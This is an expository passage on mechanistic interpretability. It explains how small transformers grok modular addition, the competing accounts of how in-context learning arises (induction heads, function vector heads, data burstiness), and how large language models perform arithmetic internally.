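Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies instead: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two scores nearly cancel. If all five waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, off by 16, scores about 2.6. A multiplier of about 6 is then enough.

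The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus $P$. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that if the frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to $\log P$ is enough for the correct answer to score comfortably above the others. They then trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies the networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve.

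### Checking the mechanism against the network

The formula above shows that a network could add this way. To show that this one did, Nanda and colleagues looked for sines and cosines in its weights. A modulus of 113 has 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding had appreciable weight at only six of them, and the rest of the network used five of those six. The weights from the MLP to the scores were almost entirely sines and cosines of those five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their total size. A sum of five terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

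The ablations were a stricter test. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, presumably because the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers blocked the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for guessing evenly among 113 answers. So the five frequencies were necessary in the network, and in the scores they were sufficient on their own.

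Individual units fitted less closely. A single-frequency formula accounted for most of the activity of 433 of the 512 MLP units, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Four more networks, trained from other seeds, also used the trigonometric method, but each used its own three or four frequencies.

The method also appears in other set-ups. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that did modular addition with pictures. Similar waves occur in large language models.

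### What changed while the test score stayed flat

Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing only those five frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for sums it had previously memorised.

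Training fell into three phases. In the first 1,400 passes the network memorised, and the five frequencies did nothing useful. From then until about pass 9,400 the circuit formed: excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000 the memorised answers faded, and the test loss suddenly dropped. Most of the circuit was therefore in place before the test results improved, but until then memorisation was interfering with the network's answers to unseen sums.

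In the dispute over emergent abilities, Schaeffer and colleagues traced sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Scoring can't fully explain the jump here, because test loss is continuous and also fell suddenly. But steady progress did underlie the sudden change, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Detecting that progress required knowing the network's final frequencies, which nobody knows in advance, and Nanda and colleagues say their measures can't predict when a network will grok.

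The second how-possible question has at least a partial answer. Once the network gets every training sum right, its loss can still fall as it gives the right answers higher probability. Training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. So after the network had memorised its sums, training could still move it to a solution that needed smaller weights.

### When grokking happens

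Nanda and colleagues varied the share of sums in the training set. With 10% or 20%, the network had not generalised after 40,000 passes. With 30% to 50%, it grokked, taking longer with less data. With 60% or more, it learned the unseen sums along with the training ones, without a delay. A limited training set is therefore necessary for grokking but not for learning to add.

Without weight decay the network didn't grok, and the researchers saw no sign of the circuit forming. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, it did grok at two of the three settings they tried. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking. Other groups have seen grokking with neither weight decay nor dropout, though it is slower and harder to produce. In Mackie's terms, weight decay was a non-redundant part of this set of conditions for grokking, but other sets can produce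 it without weight decay.

The modulus mattered too. When trained on 30% of the sums, the network needed five times as much weight decay to grok with a modulus of 53 (about 840 examples), but generalised at once with a modulus of 401 (about 48,000 examples).

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an account that fits this pattern. They write what training minimises as

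$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the usual loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. Two kinds of circuit can answer the training sums, one that memorises them and one that generalises. Each can lower the first term by producing larger scores, but larger scores need larger weights, which raise the second. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. On their account grokking needs a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and training then gradually shifts weight to the generalising circuit.

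They tested these ingredients in a simulation where training could strengthen either of two fixed lookup tables, one right on all the sums and the other right only on the training sums. The simulation reproduced grokking when the generalising table needed smaller weights for the same output but strengthened more slowly. When that table needed larger weights instead, the test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, the test loss fell without a delay. This shows that the ingredients can produce grokking, but not that they did so in the transformer.

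Varma and colleagues got firmer evidence by asking how efficiency should depend on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every additional sum, so it should become less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already answers the additional sums, so its efficiency shouldn't change. At some critical size the two should be equally efficient. They tested four predictions, using transformers and the modulus 113:

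- **Efficiency.** Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights for the same scores as the training set grew. Networks that had generalised did not.
- **Ungrokking.** The researchers took a network that had learned all the sums and continued training it on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero.
- **No effect of decay strength.** Weight decay penalises both circuits, so its strength shouldn't change which is more efficient. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
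- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and a middling test score. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did.

The ungrokking results are the most persuasive because the theory predicted in advance that a network would lose the ability, roughly when this would happen, and which factors would make no difference. Semi-grokking is weaker support because it was rare and the theory was also consistent with one circuit dominating in every run.

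Large initial weights can also cause the delay. Varma and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues produced grokking on tasks unrelated to arithmetic by starting from very large weights. The network memorises quickly, and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights to a size at which the network generalises. Varma and colleagues doubt that this causes the delay in modular addition, but they don't know what does.

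### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 of the mechanism, as described so far, relies on attention to multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to weight every position equally. The networks with fixed attention also reached perfect accuracy, even though fixed attention can only add the two embeddings.

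Zhong and colleagues named Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, where the toppings would be. The line from the centre through that point depends only on the sum, so the network can work out the answer from the slice the point lies in. The point may lie on either side of the centre, which is why slices come in opposite pairs. For each frequency the scores are

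$$\left|\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the clock's score multiplied by the point's distance from the centre. For 3 + 5 with the modulus 7, the distance is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.23 higher than its neighbours, compared with 0.38 for the clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other and average to the centre, as do 2 and 8, so one frequency doesn't distinguish these pairs. Using other frequencies, which put the numbers in a different order, compensates for this.

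The formula predicts that a pizza network will give the right answer a lower score when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. In the example network with fixed attention, the right answer's score depended strongly on $a-b$. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of that network's circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the circle's scores and the clock formula for 75%. In the example network with ordinary attention, the right answer's score depended much less on $a-b$. The researchers also blended the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention grew, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

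How can the MLP produce the pizza formula, when its units only add and cut off negative values? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a network with no attention at all and found a pattern that supplies the answer. Each unit's incoming weights followed a single wave with some starting angle $\phi$, and its outgoing weights followed a wave of the same frequency that started at $2\phi$. Up to a constant, such a unit holds

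$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(w a + \phi) + \cos(w b + \phi)\big)$$

and adds that amount times $\cos(w c + 2\phi)$ to the score of $c$. A single unit gives a poor guide to the answer. But the starting angles were spread evenly around the circle, and averaging over all of them gives exactly

$$\frac{2}{3\pi}\,\left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is the pizza formula times a constant. With a finite number of units the average is approximate, and He and colleagues describe it as a majority vote in which the units' errors cancel.

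McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. With that theorem, one can sometimes recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, a unit with a given frequency is active for a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle. Each group contains too many answers to identify the correct one, but groups from several frequencies have only one answer in common. McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that carry out the same search procedure with different data structures.

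Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and examined the inputs to the MLP units of one frequency. The inputs should have formed a circle if attention had already added the angles, but they formed a filled disc, as in a pizza network. Across 703 trained networks, those with fixed and ordinary attention gave nearly the same results. A third design, which passes the two embeddings to the MLP side by side instead of adding them, gave a doughnut-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of this surface.

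This casts doubt on step 2 of the original mechanism, at least as a description of where the multiplication happens. Steps 1 and 3 are safer, because both accounts have circular embeddings and final weights that follow sines and cosines. Whether the networks count as using one method or two depends on the question being asked. The shared method is enough to explain how a network can do modular addition at all, but predicting which sums a network with only one circle will get wrong requires knowing how strongly its scores depend on $a-b$.

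Neither account clearly covers all the networks. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular embeddings. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later.

### Proofs as a measure of explanation

The percentage of variation that such a mechanism accounts for is one measure of how much of a network it explains, but it doesn't show how much the unexplained part could matter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes turning the explanation into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure, and judging the explanation by that proof.

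Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this is feasible only when there are few inputs. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, while picking the largest of four numbers between 1 and 64 has nearly 17 million. Suppose someone explains a network that does the second task by saying that an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. They might then be able to prove the network's accuracy by checking how the head treats pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096. If the explanation is wrong, this shorter proof will fail or guarantee only a low accuracy.

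*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes a good explanation of a network, describes the method as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case accuracy. With a good explanation, the program needs little computation to return a figure close to the network's true accuracy. An explanation therefore has to be both accurate and simple to do well. A vague explanation can look simple without being accurate, and a complete list of inputs and outputs is perfectly accurate but not simple.

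*Compact Proofs* tried this on small attention-only transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Using more knowledge of the mechanism gave shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. If 100 leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.1, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 10, although random errors of that size would usually add up to about 1. A proof can therefore guarantee very little even when the explanation is nearly right.

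*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied the approach to pizza networks. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed what the MLP does by listing its output for every input, a check that an explanation should make unnecessary. The 2024 paper treats the MLP as doing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of a finite number of strips. The average over starting angles above is such a sum, with each unit as one strip.

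### Why these waves formed

A proof of this sort would be just as valid if someone had set the weights by hand, so it can't explain why training produced them. Nanda et al.'s mechanism doesn't explain why their network settled on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 when other seeds led to others. For a simpler network, He et al. proved, under simplifying assumptions, that one frequency comes to dominate each unit during training. It is the one that starts out largest and whose incoming and outgoing waves are already closest to lining up, so the random initial weights determine which frequency each unit learns.

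*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that He and colleagues' analysis assumes waves are the right description of the weights, because it describes them as a combination of waves from the start. Waves can represent modular addition, but that doesn't mean that training has to produce them. To explain why it does, the paper looks instead at which statistics of the training examples most influence how the weights change.

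Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, but nobody has explained why.

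## In-context learning: one capability, several proposed conditions

The modular addition networks kept everything they had learned in their weights. A language model can also pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Suppose the prompt contains a dozen lines, and those with a month and an animal are labelled 0, while those with a month and a fruit are labelled 1. A large model will often label the next line correctly, even though the labelling scheme is new to it.

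Some earlier networks could also learn in context, but researchers had trained them to do so by shuffling the labels in every training sequence, so that memorising them was useless. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. An explanation therefore has to cover both how a network with fixed weights can learn anything new and why training produces this ability when it isn't part of the objective.

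### Two heads and five tokens

Suppose a transformer has read the tokens A B C A B. If the pattern continues, the next token is C. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can together predict C. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it could attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets.

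The head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before, and adds what it finds there to the running vector. Each position then holds two pieces of information:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Preceding token | none | A | B | C | A |

The head in the later layer, called the induction head, takes its query from the top row and its keys from the bottom row. At position 5 the query is B, and the only matching key is at position 3. The head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the score of C.

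This works for any A, B and C, including random strings that never occurred in training. It also answers the first question. The weights contain a fixed lookup procedure, while the fact that C follows B is in the running vectors, which the network computes anew for each prompt.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. When the input is a random sequence that repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time and raises that token's score. Different circuits can meet this definition. In GPT-2, the researchers saw evidence of one in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it.

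Redwood Research, a safety research group, tested how much of a real head the simple description captures in two-layer models. It replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. For the first head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating it. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%, leaving about a quarter of its attention's contribution unexplained.

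### A sudden change early in training

People use "in-context learning" for two capabilities. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and the model has to solve the next. The other, which Olsson and colleagues studied, is any improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If the loss is 0.4 lower at the later position, the right token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability there, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$.

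They tracked this score during the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights. In standard models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until roughly 2.5 billion tokens into training. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached 0.4, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Standard one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little of the ability. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because loss is continuous.

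Individual predictions changed as induction heads would change them. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing later occurrences of "Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn to combine heads across layers for the first time in this window, which would let induction heads and many other mechanisms form at the same time. For the large models, they also had only about 15 saved copies from all of training, so the two changes may look closer in time than they were.

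After the window, the score is about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. The larger model predicts better throughout, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the subtraction cancels that out. By this measure the large model is no better at in-context learning than the tiny one, so the score captures little of what impressed people about GPT-3.

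### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues then ablated attention heads one at a time in their small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the score came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually increased in-context learning by this measure, apparently because the damaged model used the context to predict tokens that the intact model could predict without it. The results for small models with MLPs are harder to interpret, since an MLP may depend on a head's output in complicated ways. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the large models.

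Ablation shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether training had to produce it. To learn about training, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture and trained new networks.

The circuit above needs two layers only because the key at position 3 has to carry information about position 2. So the researchers gave each head an extra number $s$ between 0 and 1, which training adjusts along with the weights and which blends each position's key with the key before it. If $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, the blended one is

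$$\text{key}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The head is ordinary when $s$ is 1, but when $s$ is 0, position 3 has the key from position 2, which is the key for B. A single head can then match the B at position 5 with position 3 and copy the C. This is called a smeared key.

One-layer models with smeared keys gained in-context learning, and two-layer models gained it earlier in training than they did without smeared keys, as expected if induction heads produce the ability.

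This result is stronger evidence than the ablations, because a network can lose an ability for many reasons when someone removes part of it. Here the researchers gave one-layer models the one thing they lack according to the proposed mechanism, and the ability appeared. The result also counts against the idea that the improvement comes from learning to combine layers in general, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine.

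It also shows that a second layer, which looked like a necessary condition, is necessary only relative to the standard transformer recipe. The ability depends on keys that reflect the preceding token, and a second layer is only one way to provide them.

Still, Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and a head with smeared keys could use the preceding token for purposes other than induction. They also warn that the experiment identifies a minimal mechanism. Larger models may have other mechanisms or switch from one to another during training.

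### Which heads do few-shot tasks?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also explain few-shot learning, by matching tokens that are similar instead of identical. In their largest model, they found induction heads that did more than copy. One attended to corresponding words across English, French and German versions of the same sentence. When given labelled lines like the months and animals above, another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. But these were a few selected examples, and even when a head attends to the right line, the model's answer may not depend on it.

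Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. The rival is the function vector head, whose output represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find such heads, they used a form of activation patching:

1. Record a head's average output on prompts with correctly solved examples.
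2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Insert the recorded average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

They then ablated up to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy, but heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so the researchers also tested removing each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. With the top 2% of function vector heads spared, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy considerably.

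The order was reversed on the loss-based score. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads had the larger effect, although the difference shrank as models grew. So the two papers disagree mostly because they measured different capabilities.

Induction heads may still matter for how models learn to do few-shot tasks. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads are a stepping stone. If so, a model would need them during training but could do without them afterward. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction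 heads appeared, well before function vector heads did, so something other than function vector heads was probably contributing at that stage.

Architecture also affects the balance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rely more on induction heads if they grow deeper during training by copying layers or if they run the same layers repeatedly. Most of the strongest induction heads in the grown model came from copies of early ones. Function vector heads again emerged later than induction heads.

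### Bursts and rare classes

The second question was why training produces the ability. Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the answer in the training data in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Natural text is bursty, meaning that a word tends to appear in clusters. For example, a surname may be rare in the language as a whole but occur ten times on one page.

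They trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight images with their labels and then a ninth image, whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In bursty sequences, however, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label from there instead. (A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the commonest label wouldn't work.)

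To find out which method a network had learned, the researchers tested it on new characters that they randomly labelled 0 or 1. Memorized labels don't help with these characters, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences grew, and as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 with rotated and reflected copies. The network needed both burstiness and many characters. Giving each character several possible labels helped too. More varied drawings also helped, apparently because the variation hindered memorising more than it hindered copying from the context.

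Most of these networks could memorise or learn from the context, but not both, while large language models do both. Chan and colleagues trained a network to do both by making some characters much more common than others. They set the probability of the character with rank $x$ in proportion to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, and the third a third as often. The network then memorised the most common characters and could still learn new ones from the context. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this distribution.

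*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces the effects of burstiness, many classes and skewed frequencies in a minimal attention-only network, so these effects don't depend on the details of one large architecture.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the individual training samples that most influenced them. These samples were spread evenly through training, even though the heads formed suddenly. Inserting influential samples from earlier or later stages into a 100-step window in which the heads were forming also promoted the heads' development. The heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in the window masked. This makes it unlikely that a few special texts at the right moment cause the heads to form, but the masking covered only a short stretch of training, and the model had already learned from plenty of other text.

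### Networks without attention

Chan and colleagues also claimed that the architecture mattered. They replaced the transformer with two kinds of recurrent network, a plain one and an LSTM. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. Neither kind did better than chance on the in-context test, even with the same data, depth and number of weights as the transformer and after an extensive search over training settings.

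Recurrent networks do learn in context in some settings. In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie et al. (2022) trained LSTMs and transformers on artificial sequences from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes with unobserved states. Both types of network learned in context.

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, trained thirteen architectures on three synthetic tasks. In the simplest task, the correct answer to a prompt such as "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b" is 3. The other two tasks were to infer a linear formula from examples and to sort points into groups. Every architecture, including recurrent and convolutional networks, succeeded on the easiest versions of all three tasks. However, the stronger results from recurrent networks were hard to repeat and came from a few lucky combinations of settings.

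A more important difference from Chan and colleagues' experiment is that the rule in these three tasks changes with every prompt, so a network can lower its loss only by using the context. Chan and colleagues' networks could memorise the labels instead. A recurrent network might well learn from context when it has no alternative and memorise when it can.

In-context learning doesn't require attention either. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, report that, given the same amount of computation, plain MLPs matched transformers on synthetic tasks and beat them on some tests of relational reasoning from psychology. They leave open how MLPs would compare at a large scale on real tasks. An MLP has no attention heads, so it can't have induction heads, though it may learn something equivalent.

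Transformers themselves have more than one way of learning in context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces one circuit to a statistical induction head, which uses all the earlier occurrences of the current symbol instead of copying what followed one of them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the rule, the predicted probability that $j$ follows $i$ is

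$$\hat{p}(j \mid i) \approx \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ was followed by } j}{\text{number of times } i \text{ appeared}}$$

If A has appeared four times and B followed it three of those times, B gets a probability of 0.75. According to the book, different training data can produce the same benchmark ability through different mechanisms.

### The ability can fade

Chan and colleagues' recipe also depended on when they stopped training, 500,000 steps in. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) continued the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and the networks slowly came to rely on memorised labels. Deeper networks also lost the ability. Using more characters or a moderately skewed distribution only delayed its disappearance.

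Weight decay did better, and at suitable strengths it preserved in-context learning throughout training. This suggests that the circuit for learning from context needs smaller weights than the one for memorising. In the modular addition networks, weight decay favoured the general solution for the same reason. Weight decay helped in-context learning when applied to the MLPs or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This fits earlier evidence that networks store memorised facts in their MLPs.

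Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, worked out what happens inside a smaller network, with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two labelled images of characters, then a final one for the network to label. Late in training, if the researchers swapped the two labels, the network gave the label it had learned in training, not the one beside the matching image. But if the right label was missing from the prompt, it did barely better than chance. It had learned which label belonged to each character, but could use that knowledge only to choose between the labels in the prompt.

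The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch. Before it, the first-layer heads attended to the preceding position, which made the second-layer heads part of an induction circuit. Afterward, the first-layer heads attended to their own positions, and the same second-layer heads picked out the remembered label. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier copies of the network, those copies still learned from context, except for copies from the very start of training. So finding these heads in a network doesn't show that it can learn in context.

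The shared heads also help explain why the ability appears at all. Training stalled for a long time on data that allowed only in-context learning, but it progressed quickly when the researchers supplied second-layer weights from the end of an ordinary run. In this network, in-context learning emerged more easily when the data also allowed the strategy that would later replace it.

Singh and colleagues reasoned that in-context learning is eventually replaced because it has to match two different drawings of the same character. When they trained again with the matching image in the prompt identical to the final one, the ability lasted, and in a 12-layer transformer it showed no sign of fading. The researchers didn't test large language models in either study. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that nobody had reported fading in those models because natural text contains many rare words,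 which might prevent it.

### Which conditions survive

| Proposed condition | Where the evidence supports it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A second layer | Standard transformers, on the loss-based score | One-layer transformers with smeared keys |
| Induction heads | Small attention-only transformers, on the loss-based score | Few-shot accuracy in finished language models with over a billion weights |
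| Attention | Chan and colleagues' comparison with recurrent networks | Synthetic tasks that recurrent networks and MLPs learn |
| Bursty data with many rare classes | Characters with fixed labels | Tasks whose rule changes with every prompt |

In the last row, the rule changes with every prompt, so training rewards only the use of context, and burstiness isn't needed to encourage it. Chan and colleagues' condition therefore explains why a network learns from context when it could have memorised instead. This question is relevant to language models because text allows both memorisation and learning from context. But the evidence for the condition comes from images of characters, and nobody in these studies retrained a large language model on less bursty text.

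The best-supported condition is that a small transformer's predictions improve much between the 50th token and the 500th only if its attention keys reflect the preceding token. For few-shot learning in large models, the best evidence concerns function vector heads in trained networks, and it is still unknown what training needs to produce those heads.

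## Arithmetic in large language models: many small mechanisms

After the text "347+231=", Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, predicts 578. Because 578 is a single token in its vocabulary, the network has to produce the answer in one pass through its layers, with no calculator and no written steps. There are 501,501 sums of two whole numbers with an answer of at most 1,000, and many of them probably weren't in the training text. This looks impossible to anyone who thinks a network can add only by remembering the sum or running a program for addition.

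The small transformers trained only on modular addition learned a method that researchers could describe in a few formulas. Three teams have since studied how large language models do arithmetic. One found thousands of neurons that apply narrow rules, another found a trigonometric method, and the third found two parallel paths.

### Neurons with narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on the four basic arithmetic operations with numbers up to 1,000. They used only problems that the model answered correctly. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer.

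To check this circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{R_{\text{circuit}} - R_{\text{none}}}{1 - R_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $R$ is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any token, and $R_{\text{none}}$ is its value when every component is averaged out. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, which the paper describes as 96% of the model's performance, but this is not the percentage of problems the circuit got right. For example, if the circuit gives the right answer a score of 19 and a wrong one a score of 20, and $R_{\text{none}}$ is 0.5, then its faithfulness is 0.9 although its answer is wrong.

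They then looked at single neurons, the units inside an MLP. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. When they plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem, most showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, or to one of the two numbers being even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules like these. They counted a match if the overlap between the problems that most strongly activated the neuron and those the rule covers met a threshold of 0.6.

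Crude rules can give an exact answer if enough of them are combined. Take 226 − 68 = 158, and suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results from 140 to 165, and a third boosts results ending in 8. Then 158 gets a boost from all three neurons, while 148 and 168 each get a boost from only two.

Removing every neuron of one rule type lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by 29 points on average, from 95%. The model still solved many of these problems, partly because neurons for other rules still contributed to the right answer. Removing neurons of several types whose rules applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

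The model's mistakes were harder to explain. On average, the problems it got wrong had more rule neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's score. Nikankin and colleagues had suspected instead that too few rules covered the problems it got wrong.

They also tracked the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, starting from the earliest saved copy that was good at arithmetic. The rules built up gradually and showed no sign of replacing an earlier method. In the modular addition networks, by contrast, memorised answers came first and then faded.

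### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how a model represents a number. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. In GPT-J, a formula with nine terms captures most of what the model uses about a number $a$ when it adds:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

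Each value of $T$ gives a circle that $a$ goes round once every $T$ steps. A circle and a straight line together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the same word for four circles that share a line. To add two numbers, the model would turn each circle by both amounts, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59 the positions are:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
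| $T = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $T = 5$ | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| $T = 10$ | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| $T = 100$ | 36 | 59 | 95 |

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal values for the new number with those for the original. This raised the score of the original sum's answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Patching in only the part of those values that the helix formula captures raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect.

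Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into output scores. When they kept only 1% of the neurons and replaced the rest with averages, GPT-J still got 80% of the tested sums right. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with formulas based on the helix worked about three quarters as well.

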